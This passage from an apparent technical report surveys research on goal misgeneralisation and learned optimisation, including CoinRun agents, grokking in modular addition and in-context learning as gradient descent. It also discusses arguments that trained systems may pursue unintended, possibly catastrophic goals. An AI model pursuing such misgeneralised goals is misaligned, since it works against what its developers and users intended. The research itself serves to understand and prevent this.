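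When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere. Varying the location was less effective in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner. They enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

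The researchers also investigated which wrong goal the CoinRun agents had learned. It could have been "go right" or "go to the wall", since the coin had always been beside the end wall. They built levels in which the character could pass through this wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept going right and passed through. But its value function, which training uses to improve the policy, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall. The presence of a coin made no detectable difference to these values in 950 test images. A policy that chose moves by comparing these values would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. So the policy was not searching with the value function as its criterion, though this does not exclude search with some other criterion.

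None of this shows that the networks search internally, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation. Heuristics such as "run right" and "jump when something is in the way" could explain what the CoinRun agents did. The experiments compare how the same network behaves on two kinds of level, rather than comparing a network that searches with one that retrieves its answers.

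Another of their games is slightly stronger evidence for heuristics. In Keys and Chests, which Barnett had suggested, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. The researchers trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. The agent seems to have been following a rule about key-shaped things, although a search with a bad model of the game could make the same mistake.

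Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum gives the probability of the path if it came from something pursuing a reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The right-hand sum gives its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to inputs, averaged over possible rules. $\eta$ is the prior weight of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

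They tried the test on artificial paths across a grid of 20 by 20 squares. For paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.067. The test therefore separates competent from incompetent failure, but it can't separate search from lookup. A table that stored, for every square, the first step towards the old goal would produce the same efficient paths as a search and get the same score. (The devices in this test react only to the kind of square in front of them, so a table like this is not among them.)

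### Does training favour search?

A system that uses simple heuristics can therefore competently do the wrong thing in simple games. Hubinger replied to Barnett that more dangerous capabilities probably need optimisation. If so, it is important to know whether training tends to produce networks that search.

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that it might. One is the diversity of tasks. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose that training can apply $P$ bits in total, and that there are $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network's responses to each situation, or on building a network that can itself apply $x$ bits to whatever situation it meets. If building such a network costs $f(x)$ bits, the best choice is

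$$x^\star = \arg\max_{x}\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Tuning has to cover all $N$ situations, so the bits left for tuning are divided by $N$, whereas all of the network's own optimisation goes into the situation at hand.

For example, take $P = 10{,}000$ and an invented function $f(x) = x^2$. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 5, which raises the total for each situation only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 situations, the best $x$ is 50, and the total rises from 100 to 125. With 200 situations, the best $x$ is 100, which uses all of $P$ to build a network that optimises for itself and doubles the total from 50 to 100.

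Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that each situation needs a completely different policy, so nothing learned for one situation helps with another. But long addition involves no search and still works for sums the pupil has never seen. Where a compact algorithm or a widely useful heuristic exists, diverse tasks may favour it over search.

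Their other reason for expecting search is description length, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes. If training is biased towards short descriptions, it might produce a search program even when the network is trained on only one maze. The paper also gives reasons why training might not produce search. Rules are enough for a game as simple as noughts and crosses. A penalty on computing time favours heuristics worked out in advance, though if a learned optimiser arose anyway, the same penalty would push it towards objectives that are quick to compute but inaccurate. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

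Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the argument from description length. Short programs can be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it repeatedly until it is in order. People like short programs because a programmer's time costs more than a computer's, but gradient descent has a huge number of parameters to adjust and a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov's illustrative limits are at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Evaluating each candidate uses part of this budget that could have gone to a better set of heuristics. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no good shortcut.

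John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that Vendrov had an inefficient kind of search in mind. People planning a trip to the shops start with the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in the calendar, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be at that time, rather than inventing hundreds of complete plans and rejecting most of them. A route-finding program in a maze can save work in a similar way. It calculates the distance to the goal as if there were no walls, which is easy, and uses that distance to choose which partial routes to extend first. This method works for any destination, and the same procedure can solve smaller problems within the larger one, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento on the way to Seattle. Wentworth concludes that training on varied problems should favour one reusable procedure that accepts many different goals.

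Vendrov and Wentworth were partly using different definitions of search. Vendrov meant a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, which is close to how this report uses the word. Wentworth meant any process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan. A program that scores partial routes and extends the most promising one is search in both senses. But Vendrov pointed out that Wentworth's definition also covers solving simultaneous equations by elimination, a compact algorithm that compares no candidates. So Wentworth's argument, if it succeeds, shows that training favours general problem-solvers, some of which might not search. These would still raise the safety concern, because a procedure that accepts any goal can be given the wrong one. Wentworth also sees an opportunity, since researchers who found such a procedure inside a network might be able to give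 it a better goal.

Vendrov conceded that general methods for generating heuristics, such as ignoring the walls, were a strong argument for expecting efficient search inside networks, and now thought such search substantially more likely. But Vendrov held that solving problems within problems favours search only in networks with loops, and the transformers behind most language models have none. This limit matters less for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because each word it writes becomes input for the next step. Hubinger and colleagues had already listed the ability to save and recall intermediate results among the conditions that favour learned optimisers.

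Vendrov did not change his view on description length. He argued that gradient descent prefers small weights, which are not the same as short descriptions. If training found short programs, he reasoned, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters, but as of 2022 they could shrink it only to about half before performance collapsed. Far smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, although their developers trained them on more text rather than just compressing the older model. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had calculations suggesting that small weights and short descriptions may be closely related, and Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux.

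In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024), Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their argument on what the task requires instead of how the model is trained. To succeed at original scientific research, they argue, a system must achieve an outcome despite varied obstacles that nobody has met before. They conclude that AI systems able to do such work will be "well described as taking actions in order to achieve goals", and that systems built with current methods will pursue unintended and catastrophic goals. The quoted description concerns behaviour, so it could also fit a system that does not search, such as a very large collection of heuristics, if one could cope with so many new obstacles.

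## What does modular addition show about memorised and computed answers?

To add two numbers modulo $p$, add them, divide by $p$ and keep the remainder. Hours on a clock work this way with $p = 12$. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Researchers often use $p = 113$, so the numbers run from 0 to 112 and there are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible questions. That is few enough to check every one, which researchers can't do with a language model. A network could store the answers or compute them, and researchers have worked out in unusual detail what trained networks do.

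In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) treated this kind of task as filling in the blanks of a table. They trained a small transformer on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. In one experiment, they trained the network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of success on the held-out entries until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking.

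Grokking takes longer when there are fewer training examples. On one table, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in the training set, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the typical wait for success on held-out entries by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, the networks succeeded on training and held-out entries at nearly the same time. For the formula $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training examples and never succeeded on held-out entries in the time allowed, even when they had trained on 95 per cent of the table.

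### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113, about 3,830 of them, and tested it on the rest. The network learned to represent the numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours. Adding angles gives addition modulo 113 because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

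In detail, the network turns each number $a$ into the angle $2\pi k a/p$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how many times the sequence from 0 to $p-1$ winds around the circle. Write $w_k$ for $2\pi k/p$, and $A$ and $B$ for the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines these by the school identities for the sum of two angles:

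$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

A third identity compares this total with $C$, the angle $w_k c$ of each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

The result is 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because the two angles then coincide, and less than 1 for every other $c$. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, so that, apart from a weight on each frequency, the score for an answer is

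$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, each number is worth a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The angle for 3 is 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The angle for 5 is 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The first identity gives $(-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) = 0.623$, and the second gives 0.782. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, which is the angle for 1. Scoring all seven answers at frequencies 1 and 2 gives:

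| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would separate the right answer from its nearest rival by only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

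This compact algorithm, like long addition, includes a small table, because the network has to store a cosine and a sine for every number at every frequency. The table holds 1,130 values, compared with 12,769 entries in a complete table of answers.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the regular waves in its activations, since the waves might be a by-product of some other method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much larger, while removing other frequencies did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the parts their explanation left out had been slightly worsening the network's performance.

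They also found that 433 of the network's 512 hidden units closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 units with the formula raised the error by only 3 per cent, from a tiny starting value, and changed no answers. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the network kept working with the proposed algorithm in place of its own parts.

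Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to trace how the network changed during training. At each stage they measured how well it would do on its training pairs without those frequencies, and how well it would do with only those frequencies. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, it relied increasingly on the Fourier algorithm to answer the training pairs. The error stayed low on training pairs and high on held-out pairs during this period, so anyone watching only those two figures would have seen almost no change. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution faded and the network suddenly began to answer held-out pairs correctly.

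A network can change from lookup to a compact algorithm while its measured performance stays the same. This change is harder to detect as it happens than afterwards. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive measures of the change from the finished mechanism, then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when a network would start to succeed on held-out examples.

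### Why the memorised answers fade

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by the cost of each solution. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The quantity that training reduces is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ is the error on the training examples, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the parameters and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Even after the network gets every training answer right, it can lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ further by giving those answers higher scores, which normally takes larger parameters. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network efficient if it produces high scores from small parameters. When two mechanisms both give the right answers, training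 gradually shifts towards the more efficient one.

The penalty for memorising grows with every example, while the penalty for an algorithm that handles new examples stays the same however many there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Fourier algorithm needs parameters of size 30 to give confident answers, while memorising needs size 20 for 500 pairs and size 40 for 5,000. Multiplying half the square of each size by $\alpha$ gives a penalty of $450\alpha$ for the algorithm, and $200\alpha$ or $800\alpha$ for memorising. The network should therefore memorise the answers when there are 500 pairs and compute them when there are 5,000. The two penalties are equal at a critical dataset size somewhere in between. Since $\alpha$ multiplies both penalties, changing it should not change that size.

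Grokking also requires the efficient solution to be slower to learn than memorisation. Otherwise the network would learn to compute answers from the start, and generalisation would not be delayed.

Varma and colleagues tested whether memorising more examples requires larger parameters. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and compared them with networks whose scores came almost entirely from the Fourier pattern. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, and the others did not.

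A more surprising prediction was that further training on less data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113 until every answer was right, then continued training on a small random subset of the same correct examples. Accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed, almost to zero for the smallest subsets, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed perfect. The collapse began abruptly below a certain subset size, which hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. The researchers call this effect ungrokking, and they also found it in other tables of modular arithmetic and permutations.

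Ungrokking shows that a network can lose a compact algorithm if further training makes a lookup table more efficient. Tests on the examples still used in training would not reveal the loss.

The critical size is less definite than the theory suggests. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, whereas a network starting from random parameters needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six settled at partial success, apparently with both mechanisms active. They call the critical size an oversimplified concept because the random starting point affects which version of the algorithm a network finds.

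Varma and colleagues' account also depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient solutions, but they did not test this. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) instead emphasise the size of the parameters. They argue that a network with large parameters can fit the training examples, but that success on new ones requires a size in a narrower range, which the network may take a long time to reach. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. The two explanations are compatible. Varma and colleagues accept that oversized parameters can cause the delay, but expect it to have another cause in modular addition.

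### The clock and the pizza

Other networks reach a perfect score on modular addition by a different calculation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method "the pizza" and the one that Nanda and colleagues found "the clock". Both place the numbers on a circle. The clock adds the two numbers' angles by multiplying sines and cosines. The pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction from the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

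At one frequency, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 every time, while the pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The factor is the same for every $c$, so the pizza still ranks the right answer first, but for 2 + 6 the margin is so small that slight errors elsewhere in the network could change the ranking. The problem is worse on a 12-hour clock, where 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre even though their sums differ. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually closer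 together at another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each input, and it learned the clock method. In the other, they fixed attention to weight the inputs equally, and it learned the pizza method. Both answered every question correctly, but only the pizza network's scores for possible answers depended on the difference between the two numbers being added. When the researchers reduced each network to its three main circles, the clock network still answered every question correctly, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent.

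Many networks did neither. Only about a third of the study's one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for later work.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. To add 29 and 13 modulo 35, for example, one can work modulo 5 and modulo 7 separately. The remainders of the sum are 2 and 0. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and 7 is the only number below 35 in both groups.

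A prime such as 59 or 113 can't be split this way, but the frequencies can do something similar. In the table for 3 + 5 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, because their members are close together on the circle for that frequency but not strictly equivalent. On their account, individual units in the network respond to such groups, and the output combines them to single out the answer.

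The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks $m$ of them at random for a modulus $n$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $n = 113$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times larger needs only eight. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this slow growth in trained networks. They also found that replacing units with idealised waves mostly left accuracy at 100 per cent in networks of one to four layers. They could not explain why some one-layer networks, which have no learned representation of their inputs, use every available frequency.

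Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that both run breadth-first search but store their lists differently. This comparison fairly describes what they share, but we could not have predicted from it that the pizza network makes mistakes after losing parts that the clock network does not need.

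### How reliably networks grok

Most of these studies examine a few networks in depth, but Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a small transformer (11,856 parameters) many times to measure how often it grokked. Grokking was defined as reaching 70 per cent accuracy on held-out questions. On addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 pairs in the training set, the transformer grokked in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, in 90 per cent with a moderate amount, and never with ten times that amount.

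Rounding errors alone could change whether a run succeeded. Running the same training on four processor threads instead of one changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects rounding, yet it reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 runs. Some runs gained the ability and others lost it, so the total number of successes rose only from 74 to 81. A single run is therefore poor evidence about whether a training method leads to lookup or to computation. Ootani also looked for the circle of numbers in this network's learned representations and didn't find it, so a network this small may not learn the clock method.

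Another experiment by Ootani shows that success on new questions does not rule out lookup. The task was $(a \times b + c \times d)$ modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible questions. A single network trained on 160 of them never grokked in ten attempts. Ootani then divided the same number of examples between two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, and joined them together. At moderate weight decay, the pair grokked in all ten attempts, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. Some of this accuracy came from memory. In one attempt, the pair scored 97 per cent on questions that needed a sum the addition network had seen in training, and 10 per cent on the rest. Two small tables and a fixed way of combining them can thus answer thousands of questions that neither table contains.

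Networks can also reach a compact algorithm without grokking. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied the size of transformers learning modular division. They measured how long each size took to memorise an equal amount of random data, and how long it took to succeed on held-out divisions. Smaller networks memorised slowly and generalised without delay, even when they were large enough to memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later. The size at which the two times were equal roughly predicted where grokking would begin, although it began in networks about a third smaller. At the largest primes they tried, 197 and 199, no network size showed the delay in every one of its ten runs.

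Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found a similar effect of size in ordinary addition and subtraction of single digits. They left the four questions that combine 5 and 7 out of the training data. Their smallest successful network, with about 1,460 parameters, got all four right in every trial. Three larger networks, with up to 10.6 million parameters, got none right, and the largest still failed after 1.5 million training steps. Four questions make a very small test, however. On questions with numbers from 10 to 19, the small network scored zero in addition and 4.75 per cent in subtraction. It had learned something that could answer the missing single-digit questions but was not a general procedure for adding.

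### Grokked circuits and new facts

Modular addition offers no new facts to learn after training, but the task that He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* does. In this task, a network combines two stored facts. For example, if it has stored that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to give the birth year of Barack's wife. They used transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, and trained them on 40,000 invented facts. For 2,000 of these, training included the fact itself but no question that combined it with another.

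The networks eventually grokked such questions, after about a million steps. He and colleagues decoded the activations in the middle layers and found that the networks first retrieved the linking person (Michelle, in the example) and then used that person to retrieve the answer. The general method here is two lookups in a row. A network that trained on combined questions for all the facts retrieved the linking person in the same way within 300,000 steps, so a million steps weren't necessary.

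He and colleagues then taught the networks 2,000 new facts, and the method transferred only in part. If a new fact came first in the chain, the network could combine it with an old one at once. If it came second, the network still found the linking person but couldn't produce the answer without either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts.

One network gives a closer comparison of matching behaviour with different internals. It had trained on extra questions in which the 2,000 facts always came second. It did about as well as the others on the original test, and its accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but its middle layers did not represent the linking person. After it learned the new facts, it could not combine them with old ones at all, as would be expected if its internal method was less general. However, the experiment can't show that the internal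 difference caused this failure, because the network had also trained on different questions and the researchers did not alter the representation of the linking person in any network to see whether the answer changed.

### What a searching network would do

None of these experiments involves search. A program could do modular addition by search, trying one answer $c$ after another until $c - b$ equals $a$ modulo 113. The Fourier algorithm first computes the angle of the sum, then scores all 113 answers and picks the highest. This last step only identifies which number has that angle, so it is no more a search than the final step of an image classifier. The evidence from modular addition compares lookup with compact algorithms, but does not show how either would compare with a network that searched.

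The task also limits what anyone can learn about new inputs, because a stored table, the clock and pizza algorithms, and a search program all give the same answers if each is correct on all 12,769 possible questions. The number 113 can't serve as a new input because the network has no symbol for it, and a new modulus would be a different task. Networks that answer every question correctly can still differ in how strongly they favour the right answer, how they respond to damage and how further training changes them. Their answers can differ only before they have mastered the table.

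## Does a transformer that learns from examples in its prompt run an optimiser?

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given "sea: mer", "house: maison" and then "dog:", it will usually continue with "chien", although the prompt doesn't mention French. This is called in-context learning. Because the model does in one forward pass what would normally take training, some researchers have proposed that the pass itself contains a training procedure, which would make the model a learned optimiser.

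Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on linear regression. In the simplest case, a prompt contains two examples (input 1 gives output 2, and input 2 gives output 4) followed by the query 3. The rule is to double the input, so the answer is 6. *Least squares*, the standard method for such problems, picks the rule with the smallest sum of squared errors on the examples.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) used inputs of 20 numbers each. Every prompt had its own hidden list of 20 weights, and each output was the sum of the input's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Least squares can recover the weights exactly from 20 examples. The trained transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The weights were new in every prompt, so the transformer could not have retrieved them from memory.

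This close match does not show how the transformer gets its answers. A program can compute the least-squares rule directly from a formula, which is a compact algorithm, or approach it by gradient descent. Both methods give the same predictions if gradient descent runs for long enough with a suitable step size.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

A transformer could carry out gradient descent surprisingly easily, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed by constructing a layer that does it. Suppose the rule is $\hat{y} = Wx$, where $W$ holds the weights. Half the average squared error on $n$ examples is

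$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - W x_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top$$

If the weights start at zero, the bracket is just $y_i$. The prediction after one step is then

$$\hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \Delta W\, x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

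This is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the query.

Attention layers compute sums of this kind. At each position in the prompt, the layer forms a "query" vector, multiplies it with a "key" vector from every example, and adds up the examples' "value" vectors, weighted by the results. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, which normally makes these weights positive and sum to one. In their construction, each position holds an input and its output side by side. The keys and queries are copies of the input, the values are copies of the output with the sign reversed, and the layer multiplies the total by $\eta/n$. The position whose output is to be predicted has a zero in the output's place. The layer adds the weighted sum to that zero, and reversing the sign of the result gives the prediction.

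For the examples above, with $\eta = 0.4$ and $n = 2$, the prediction is

$$\frac{0.4}{2}\,(2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 0.2 \times 30 = 6$$

The construction shows only that a layer can do this. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained single layers from scratch, on new problems with ten examples each. On 10,000 test problems, the layers' predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. After a rescaling that doesn't change the output, the trained parameters were also close to the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of parameters worked as well as either. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) shows that a single linear attention layer can do no better on such problems, which gives a reason why training would lead to this solution.

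### When the step size no longer fits

Now double the inputs and outputs of both examples, so that 2 gives 4 and 4 gives 8. The rule is the same and the answer to the query is still 6. But the same gradient step now predicts

$$\frac{0.4}{2}\,(4 \times 2 \times 3 + 8 \times 4 \times 3) = 0.2 \times 120 = 24$$

The layer has run the same optimisation step and got the wrong answer. Each step multiplies the error in the rule by $1 - \eta\,\overline{x^2}$, where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared input. In the original examples this average is 2.5, so the factor is 0 and one step removes the whole error. In the doubled examples it is 10 and the factor is −3, so each step triples the error and reverses its sign. After a second step, the layer would predict −48.

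A trained layer's step size is fixed in its parameters, and the best step size depends on what inputs are usually like, so even an optimiser contains something stored from training. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of the inputs, the trained layer's error rose quickly, and its error curve coincided with that of real gradient descent using the step size tuned for the old range. In this experiment, the network's failure on unfamiliar inputs was evidence that it ran an optimisation step, because gradient descent failed in the same way.

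A method that adjusts its step to the examples, such as Newton's method, would avoid the problem. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. For these examples the curvature is $\overline{x^2}$, and dividing by it gives a slope of 5/2.5 = 2 for the original pair and 20/10 = 2 for the doubled pair.

| Method | Original examples | Doubled examples |
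|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, $\eta = 0.4$ | 6 | 24 |
| Two gradient steps, $\eta = 0.4$ | 6 | −48 |
| One Newton step | 6 | 6 |

Transformers with several layers seem to make a partial correction of this kind. They outperformed plain gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, and matched a variant that first transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

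$X$ holds all the example inputs, and $\gamma$ is a small number fixed in training. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. This is a form of preconditioning, which means rescaling a problem to make it easier for gradient descent. In a transformer that applied the same layer twice, the trained parameters again matched the construction. In one with five different layers, only the predictions matched. The evidence that this transformer uses the same method internally is weaker, because the researchers had to fit ten numbers to make the predictions agree, and averaging the trained and constructed parameters made performance worse.

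Other researchers argue that transformers use second-order methods, which take account of curvature as Newton's method does. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) compared trained linear-attention models with such a method. Tests outside the range of values seen in training showed that the models had not learned the underlying linear function. In one setting, a five-layer model did better outside that range than models with seven, ten or twelve layers, although the deeper models did better inside it.

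A transformer can also use a direct formula. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* proves that transformers can implement both gradient descent and an exact formula for regression. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), some small transformers trained to output the least-squares answer mainly used such a formula, with the help of a layer that normalises its inputs. The problems were very simple, and the trained transformers also contained some other mechanism that improved the fit. Still, networks trained on much the same task can evidently learn a gradient step, a corrected gradient step or a direct formula.

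### Writing out the steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in one pass. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied a one-layer transformer that writes down each estimate of the weights and reads it back before making the next. ("Chain of thought" means intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out.) They prove that without the written steps, such a transformer can do no better than a single gradient step. By their formula, with $n$ examples and inputs of $d$ numbers, that step leaves a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the expected squared error, or about 35 per cent for 20 examples and inputs of 10 numbers. With written steps, the error shrinks at every step, and a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of $d$ is enough to make it very small.

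They also prove that the trained transformer works on some inputs unlike those it was trained on. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the new inputs, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues, $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$, are the spreads in the narrowest and widest directions. The guarantee holds if, for some positive constant $\delta$,

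$$\frac{\delta}{\eta} \le \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) \le \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma) \le \frac{2-\delta}{\eta}$$

For each step to reduce the error, the step size times the spread must stay strictly between 0 and 2 in every direction. This product is 1 for the original pair of examples and 4 for the doubled pair, which is why extra steps made the doubled case worse.

This is an unusually clear statement of when a learned optimiser will generalise, but it covers a favourable case. The proof assumes a simplified layer that starts with most of its parameters at zero. More importantly, Huang and colleagues trained the transformer on correct sequences of gradient-descent steps. It learned to imitate an optimiser shown in its training data, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' layers learned the gradient step from correct answers alone.

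### Stored tasks and new tasks

All these experiments used new hidden weights in every prompt. If the training prompts instead draw on a limited set of tasks, a network can do well by memorising the set. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on $M$ fixed tasks, $w^{(1)}$ to $w^{(M)}$, each a list of eight weights, and added random noise to the tasks' outputs. They compared the results with two ideal predictors.

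The memorising predictor assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks. It averages their weights in proportion to how well each fits the examples:

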